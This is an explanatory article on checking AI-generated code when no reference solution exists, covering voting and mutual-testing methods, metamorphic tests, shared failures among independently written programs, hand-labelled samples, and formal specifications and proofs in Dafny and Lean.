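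Increasing the variety of programs helps much more than adding inputs. With GPT-4o on the Mostly Basic problems, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Generating ten programs per task cost about $9, and generating fifty cost $44. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised the share of faulty tasks exposed only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased that share from 54% to 81%. This last gain may overstate the benefit, since a higher temperature can also add scattered mistakes that are easy to expose.

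Ranking the 16 models by incoherence also gave almost the same order as ranking them by the references, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Incoherence could therefore replace references for comparing models, as long as no model has been tuned for consistency, because a model that wrote the same wrong program every time would have an incoherence of zero.

### Letting programs and tests check each other

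To choose one program from a batch, the obvious rule is to take it from the largest group that behaves alike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, added tests to the vote. The model writes many programs and, separately, many tests, each with an input and an expected output. Any of them may be wrong. CodeT runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group:

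score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

The paper illustrates this with three programs and five tests for the task "return the square of a number". The code and tests below are invented to match the paper's pattern of which programs pass which tests.

| Generated test | `n * n` | `n ** 2` | `2 * n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `square(3) == 9` | pass | pass | fail |
| `square(0) == 0` | pass | pass | pass |
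| `square(2) == 4` | pass | pass | pass |
| `square(3) == 6` | fail | fail | pass |
| `square(1) == 2` | fail | fail | pass |

The two correct programs score 2 × 3 = 6 as a group and the doubling program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks a correct program even though the wrong one passes more tests. If the model had written one more doubling program, that group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8, and CodeT would have picked a wrong program.

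Chen and colleagues expect this to be rare because they assume that wrong programs are usually wrong in different ways and so rarely form large groups. By choosing from 100 programs for each HumanEval problem, CodeT raised the share of problems that an early OpenAI model solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8%.

The gain is smaller with newer models and fewer programs. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, reran CodeT on seven open models, choosing from ten programs. Their own method, SEP, discards programs that fail the examples in the problem statement, then uses a solver instead of generated tests to search for an input on which two of the remaining programs give different outputs. On one problem, all ten programs passed the examples, but the solver found that the list `[0, 0, -1]` made one program return 0 and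 another return 1. If the solver finds no difference in the time allowed, SEP treats the programs as equivalent and groups them together. It then submits a program from the largest group.

| How one of ten programs is chosen | HumanEval, extended tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

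SEP gets about 60% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring. Some of its lead over CodeT may come from the examples, which provide a little real reference information. Cho and colleagues warn that the largest group can be wrong when a model misreads the problem the same way each time.

A team can use the same vote to judge the tests. Generated tests are often bad, and a team without a reference may want a trustworthy test suite more than one good program. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) presents ConVerTest, a system for this.

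1. The model writes test outlines, each with an input and a function call but no expected output.
2. It completes each outline several times, and the system keeps the most common completion.
3. Separately, the model drafts several programs, asks itself questions about each draft and revises it.
4. The system runs all the programs on all the tests and groups the programs as CodeT does. The score is the number of tests passed times the square root of the group's size, so that large groups count for less.
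5. It takes a program from the winning group as a stand-in reference and keeps only the tests that this program passes.

In the squaring example, the two correct programs now outscore the doubling program by 4.24 to 4, so ConVerTest would keep the three tests they pass and discard the two false ones. If there were a second doubling program, it would instead keep both false tests and discard `square(3) == 9`, the only test that could have exposed the mistake.

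Taherkhani and colleagues hid the reference solutions from the system while it worked, then counted a test as valid if the reference solution for its task passed it. They used two sets of Python tasks, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model and task set | Valid before filtering | Valid after filtering | Valid tests discarded | Invalid tests kept |
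|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, BigCodeBench | 51% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, LBPP | 53% | 84% | 11% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 76% | 91% | 9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 73% | 88% | 7% | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini, BigCodeBench | 72% | 86% | 5% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini, LBPP | 77% | 84% | 4% | 61% |

The paper stresses precision (third column), which looks good throughout. The last column is less reassuring, since ConVerTest kept 61% of GPT-5 mini's invalid LBPP tests. This is probably because GPT-5 mini's wrong tests match its wrong programs more often than Gemma's do. Precision still stayed at 84%, mainly because most of the tests were valid to begin with.

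The researchers also had people classify 100 invalid tests. The largest group, 28%, required behaviour that the task didn't specify, so overspecified tests are common even when no one has copied details from a reference. *GenX* (2024) also found the vote weaker on tests than on programs when it compared CodeT's score with one based on pass rates. The two scores chose programs almost equally well, but on introductory problems CodeT's accuracy in choosing tests was 52%, against 62% for the alternative.

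### Relations between two outputs

Sometimes nobody knows the right output for an input, but everyone knows how it should change when the input changes. A test of such a relation is called a metamorphic test. It runs one program twice and compares the two outputs. For a function that sorts a list of numbers:

```python
assert my_sort(shuffled(items)) == my_sort(items)
assert len(my_sort(items + [5])) == len(my_sort(items)) + 1
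```

Without a reference solution, a checker can test a sorting function by changing the input and comparing the results. Shuffling the input must not change the result, and adding a number must make the result one item longer. A candidate that returns `sorted(set(items))` passes the first test, although it wrongly drops duplicates. It fails the second if the list already contains the added number.

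The method is more useful for something like search than for sorting, which is easy to check in other ways. Nobody can list every page that should come back for "cats", but a search for "cats or dogs" should find at least as many pages as a search for "cats". Barr and colleagues describe a study that tested Google and Yahoo with such relations. The study was prompted by a paper that appeared in a digital library's general search but not in its advanced search.

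If a program breaks a relation that follows from the task, the program is wrong. The first test above doesn't suit `distinct`, because it could fail a correct implementation whose output order changes when the input is shuffled. A program can also pass and still be wrong. Both sorting tests accept a function that sorts from largest to smallest. Barr and colleagues give the relation eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 as a test for a program that computes powers of *e*. A program that computed powers of 2 by mistake would also pass, since 2ᵃ × 2⁻ᵃ is also 1. Someone who writes several relations can check them like any other test suite, by planting mistakes like this one and seeing which go undetected.

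Finding good relations is the hard part, and people mostly do it by hand. A tool called Daikon can suggest rules by recording which conditions held on every observed run of a program. But these rules describe what the program does, including its bugs, so a person has to remove the wrong ones. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misjudged half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

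### Mistakes that programs share

The main objection to agreement, incoherence and mutual checking is that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. This objection doesn't apply to metamorphic tests, because they never compare one program with another.

The objection is older than language models. In N-version programming, a technique for critical systems, several teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output wins. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program for an anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss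 it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

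Copying doesn't explain the shared faults Knight and Leveson found, since each involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. Some engineers had proposed testing critical software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating matching outputs as correct, but this method would have missed mistakes like these.

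Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and didn't claim that N-version programming never works. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

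Most of these failures came from the same geometry mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several vendors' models.

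Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a trio. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the failures behind the single-program average, and one bad program is easy to outvote. Voting in trios did not always correct the mistake that many programs shared. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs, and the published figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on essentially those same inputs, so any two of the 18 would outvote a correct third. A vote among all 48 would have been right every time, since 27 of them never failed.

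Adding programs to a majority vote helps when a mistake is common but most programs avoid it, and does harm when most programs make it. Suppose programs are wrong 60% of the time on the hardest 1% of inputs, always with the same wrong output, and never wrong elsewhere. One program then fails on 0.6% of all inputs. A vote of three fails on 0.65%, slightly more often than a single program, although the estimate would be about 0.01% if we assumed that the programs fail independently.

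Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured shared failures more broadly, on 224 contest problems with 12 models and five programming languages. They excluded programs that failed three basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases 71.8% did. Because some tests are harder than others, programs will sometimes fail together without sharing a misunderstanding, but joint failures make a vote equally unreliable whatever their cause.

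Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions, and changing the programming language made only a small difference. A team that relies on agreement should therefore draw its programs from different models. Strong models from different families had the least overlap in their failures. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had about a third as many excess joint failures as two weaker models. Human solutions can also fail together, as Knight and Leveson's students show, and datasets such as HardTests take their expected outputs from human solutions that agree.

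### Hiding the references to test a substitute

A team can find out how good a substitute is by trying it on tasks that do have references and keeping the references out of its reach. Valentin and colleagues and Taherkhani and colleagues both did a version of this. To get the two error rates that a filter's user needs, the procedure would be:

1. Collect tasks with trusted references and have the model write several programs for each.
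2. Run the substitute without the references and record its verdict on every program.
3. Bring back the references, with extended tests, and label each program correct or wrong.
4. Compute the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate.

Both rates are necessary because a substitute that accepted everything would get a perfect score in a trial that used only correct programs, like Jin and Chen's first one. The substitute also has to judge the same thing in the trial as in use, so a detection rate for tasks, like the one for incoherence, can't be used in the precision formula for individual programs.

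The rates measured on benchmark tasks may not carry over to tasks that have no reference. Benchmark tasks tend to be short and clearly specified, with one valid output, and many may have been in a model's training data. Tasks without a reference are often new or hard to specify, which makes it likely that different programs will be based on the same misreading of the task.

The published results are not encouraging. ConVerTest kept 40% of GPT-5 mini's invalid tests on one set of Python tasks and 61% on the other. Among tasks with no disagreement, the error rate was 5% on HumanEval and 19% on the Mostly Basic problems. Because these rates vary so much between sets of small Python tasks, they are not a reliable guide to the rates for a company's billing system.

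A team can partly test whether the rates it measured will carry over to tasks without references. It can measure the rates on one kind of task, use them to predict the results on another kind whose references it also holds back, and compare the prediction with the actual results. The most informative tests would go from easy tasks to hard ones, or from old tasks to ones published after the model's training. A failed prediction is good evidence that the rates won't hold elsewhere. A successful one is some evidence that they will, though the tasks without references may differ in some way that none of the tested tasks do.

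### Labelling a random sample by hand

When no reference exists, a team can fall back on having people judge a small random sample of the programs it intends to use. Because the sample comes from the right tasks, the team doesn't have to assume that results from other tasks carry over. If reviewers find 8 wrong programs in a random 100, the error rate is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would need to check 59 randomly chosen programs and find none wrong.

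The sample has to include programs on which the substitute found nothing wrong, because this group contains the mistakes that the program and the substitute share. Reviewing only disagreements would make mistakes easy to find but would miss the shared ones. Suppose a team uses only the programs that others agreed with, and reviewers find 3 wrong in a random sample of 60. The estimated error rate is 5%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so any further labelling should go to this group. Estimating the error rate for all the programs would also require a sample of the disagreements, with each group's results scaled up to its full size, as in the earlier audits.

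When nobody knows the right output for the full-size problem, reviewers can often still label code by hand by choosing inputs small enough to work out. They can compare the first million digits of π with published ones, or check a scheduling program on five jobs by trying every order. These checks miss faults that appear only at full size, and metamorphic tests are better for finding those.

People are also slow and make mistakes. The two graduate students who sorted ConVerTest's 100 invalid tests by cause agreed on 79 of them, and a third person settled the rest. Two reviewers should therefore label each program separately, without seeing the substitute's verdict. If they disagree because the task doesn't specify the correct behavior, the team has to decide what that behavior should be before anyone can judge the program.

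## Formal specifications as the reference

A formal specification states in logic what a program should do, and a team can use a proof checker to test whether the program always does it. The specification takes the place of a reference solution. It defines which outputs are acceptable without giving a way to compute them, and a proof covers every allowed input instead of a sample.

### A proof of the wrong thing

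Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has preconditions, which limit the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. The keyword `ensures` marks a postcondition:

```dafny
method MySort(items: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
{
  result := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no item in the result be larger than a later one. An empty list has no items out of order, so Dafny proves that this function meets its specification, even though it throws away the input. The author forgot to require that the result contain the same items, which takes one more line:

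```dafny
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(items)
```

A multiset records how often each item occurs but not the order. With this line in place, an empty list is acceptable only when the input is empty, so the proof fails.

Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof and a small program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they write. But the checker can't detect that the specification is missing the multiset line.

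### Wrong specifications, missing proofs and faulty tools

A specification that is too weak, like the first one for `MySort`, lets wrong programs pass, while one that is too strong or contradicts itself makes correct programs fail.

A filter based on proofs also rejects correct code when nobody finds a proof. To prove something about a loop, Dafny usually needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass. If the model supplies a poor one, the proof fails and the result looks much like it would for a buggy program. Sometimes nobody knows how to write the proof. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, and found two tasks that depended on open mathematical conjectures.

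Finally, the tools can be faulty. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (a blog post on kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent tried to break the library by running it on 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. But a 156-byte file could make Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, reserve about 23 bytes of memory and copy more data than that into it. The proof was based on the assumption that the runtime works. Lean hadn't accepted a false theorem, because a different part of Lean checks proofs.

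The agent also found that a small file could crash lean-zip if it was labeled as containing exabytes of data. The fault was in the code that reads archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested much like a test suite. A reference implementation must satisfy it, mutants must violate it, and it must give the right verdict on known pairs of inputs and outputs. The table shows the results of these tests for four sorting specifications, with wrong verdicts in bold.

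| Specification | Correct sorting function | Function that always returns `[]` | `[3, 1, 3]` gives `[1, 3, 3]` | `[3, 1, 3]` gives `[1, 3]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | accepts | **accepts** | accepts | **accepts** |
| Sorted, with the same distinct values | accepts | rejects | accepts | **accepts** |
| Strictly increasing, with the same items | **rejects** | rejects | **rejects** | rejects |
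| Sorted, with the same items | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The second specification passes the reference test and rejects the mutant, but it would also accept a program that drops duplicates, a flaw visible only in the last column.

Researchers use "sound" and "complete" inconsistently for these properties. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) and Barr and colleagues' survey call a specification that accepts wrong outputs "unsound", while *SpecRL* (2026) and several similar papers call it "incomplete". The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid the confusion.

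A specification can also be weak because its precondition is too narrow. It does not constrain outputs for inputs that the precondition excludes, so adding "the list must be empty" to the good sorting specification would make it useless. *SpecRL* measures strength as the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects, and it counts every output for an excluded input as accepted. An overly narrow precondition therefore lowers the measured strength.

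*KBSpec* (2026) measures strength with mutants instead:

completeness = mutants that fail verification / all non-equivalent mutants

This score can be too high, since a mutant may fail only because the loop invariants written for the original code no longer hold. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that even a genuine rejection shows only that the specification rules out at least one wrong output.

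A stricter measure is the share of specifications that reject every mutant. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), 26% of the postconditions from the best of five models did so. The figure rises to 31% without the mutants written by language models, so it depends on which mistakes the researchers include.

Asking a model to review the specification is less reliable than running tests. *Verus-SpecGym* takes some of its tests from inputs that Codeforces contestants used to break programs. Its tests found errors in 191 specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had written and that compiled. The same model judged 49 of these (26%) to be correct.

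Detecting specifications that are too strong, like detecting tests that are too strict, requires several different correct programs per problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,403 correct and incorrect programs, with at most one correct program per problem. If the correct program for `distinct` kept elements in order of first appearance, a specification that wrongly required this order would pass.

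### Clover

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in testing a proof-based filter on programs of known correctness. The system takes a program, its formal specification and an English description, and checks that all three agree. Dafny must first prove that the program meets the specification. In five further checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original.

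For example, given only the description "sorts a list", GPT-4 would probably write a specification for `MySort` that requires the output to contain the same items as the input. Dafny couldn't prove this equivalent to the weak specification, which lacks that requirement, so Clover would reject the program.

The researchers wrote 60 textbook-style examples and four faulty versions of each. In some versions only the description was wrong, while in others they weakened the specification or changed it along with the code. They designed all 240 faulty versions so that Dafny, used on its own, would accept them.

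| Attempts per check | Correct examples accepted | Faulty versions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 0 of 240 |
| 10 | 52 of 60 (87%) | 0 of 240 |

By the rule of three, the false acceptance rate on such examples could still be as high as 1.25%, or 5% if the four versions of each example count as one independent test.

More attempts also make each check more lenient, because one success is enough to pass it. When both the description and the specification were too weak, the check that reconstructs the specification from the description rejected 44 of 60 examples with one attempt and 30 with ten. The other checks rejected the rest.

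Many of the false rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, so a current model would probably do better. Clover also requires a single correct output for each input, which is a more lasting limit. For example, it couldn't handle `distinct` unless the task fixed the order.

### Errors in specifications written by experts

Clover also exposed mistakes in existing data. The researchers ran it on 50 programs from DafnySynthesis, a benchmark with expert-written specifications. Seventeen were out of scope, mostly because they needed helper functions. Of the remaining 33, Clover accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine were wrong. Five had descriptions that contradicted the precondition, and one had a postcondition that was too weak.

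Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) write in *VeriEquivBench* that the review found five faulty specifications among the 50 (10%), while the Clover paper reports six. They then found errors or ambiguities in nine more examples (18%), for a total of 14 by their count, and could repair only eight.

Their method tests whether the specification determines the program's output. It uses Dafny to try to prove that any output satisfying the specification equals what the program returns. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as the first. For the inputs 1 and 2, the function returns 2 but the specification also allows 100, so the proof fails.

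Some of the 18% may not be real errors. The paper's main example swaps the first and last items of an array, and Zeng and colleagues object that the specification doesn't require the array's length to stay the same. In Dafny an array's length can't change, so the omission can't let a wrong program pass. The method also rejects any specification that deliberately allows several answers, such as one for `distinct` that leaves the order open.

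A passing result also doesn't show that the program is right. If the specification for `MySort` required an empty result, it would match the faulty program exactly. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5 wrote both the program and the specification for harder problems. The two matched in only 2.65% of cases, and in many of those the program was simplified and didn't do what the task asked. They therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the specification back into English so it can be compared with the task.

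### Half the references in CLEVER

The error rate in CLEVER is even higher. For each task, an agent writes a specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the benchmark's original evaluation, the best systems completed all four steps for one of the 161 tasks.

Sosso and colleagues reran the CLEVER benchmark with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings.

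In 48 of the 80, the author had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item" became "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest item". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty, so every correct program fails.

Sosso and colleagues distinguish specifications that are valid readings of the description from those an agent could prove equivalent to the reference. The table shows the results for agents with written guidelines and example tests.

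| Model | Valid, all 161 tasks | Equivalent to the reference, all 161 tasks | Valid, 80 tasks with sound references | Equivalent to the reference, 80 tasks with sound references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 | 56 | 76 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 140 | 56 | 67 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 123 | 42 | 57 | 41 |

The benchmark's scoring rejected 64% of Claude's valid specifications. Even where the reference was sound, the scoring rejected between 18% and 28% of each model's valid specifications. Many descriptions are ambiguous, most often about which inputs are legal. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's results by hand.

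Faulty reference specifications also undermine successful proofs. Claude proved programs correct against 104 of the specifications, but 34 of those specifications contained errors, so the proofs against them don't establish that the programs are correct, though they may be. For the same reason, running a reference implementation is a poor way to find faulty specifications. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications, while comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of them.

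CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. Any two specifications that no program can meet therefore count as equivalent, and two of Claude's equivalence proofs succeeded for that reason. Requiring a program that satisfies each specification would rule out such proofs.

When each agent proved its programs against its own specifications, Claude produced a valid specification and a proved program for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks (96%). GPT-5.4 did so for 90% and Kimi for 75%. For short functions like these, judging the specification is now harder than finding the proof.

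### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Proofs about real software used to take far more work. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

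The project derived each library's specification from existing tests instead of writing it from scratch. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds generated inputs to open-source software. Each library has small test programs that pass it an input and fail if it crashes. The team turned these tests into formal statements that no input can cause a failure, and Claude proved them.

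EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs on inputs under 64 MB and rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Within those limits, each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs do not cover library functions that the test programs never call.

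The properties are also much weaker than seL4's, whose proofs show that the kernel behaves as its formal specification requires. A sorting library that always returned an empty list would pass a proof that it never crashes, unless the test program also checked the output. The two projects therefore don't show how much less work the same proof now takes, but they do show that useful proofs no longer require years of expert work for each piece of software.

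Both projects reduce the number of tools that users have to trust. Even if C source code is proved correct, a faulty compiler can introduce errors into the compiled program. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) describes how the seL4 team extended its proofs to the compiled program, and Claude's proofs also concern compiled RISC-V code. Compiling the same library for another processor produces a different program, which needs its own proof. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

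Proving even limited properties of a program can expose real bugs. While building the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. This result is closer to what seL4's proofs establish, and it was possible because an agreed description of the correct behaviour already existed. Most requests to a coding model don't include such a precise description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system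 and the assumptions behind them.
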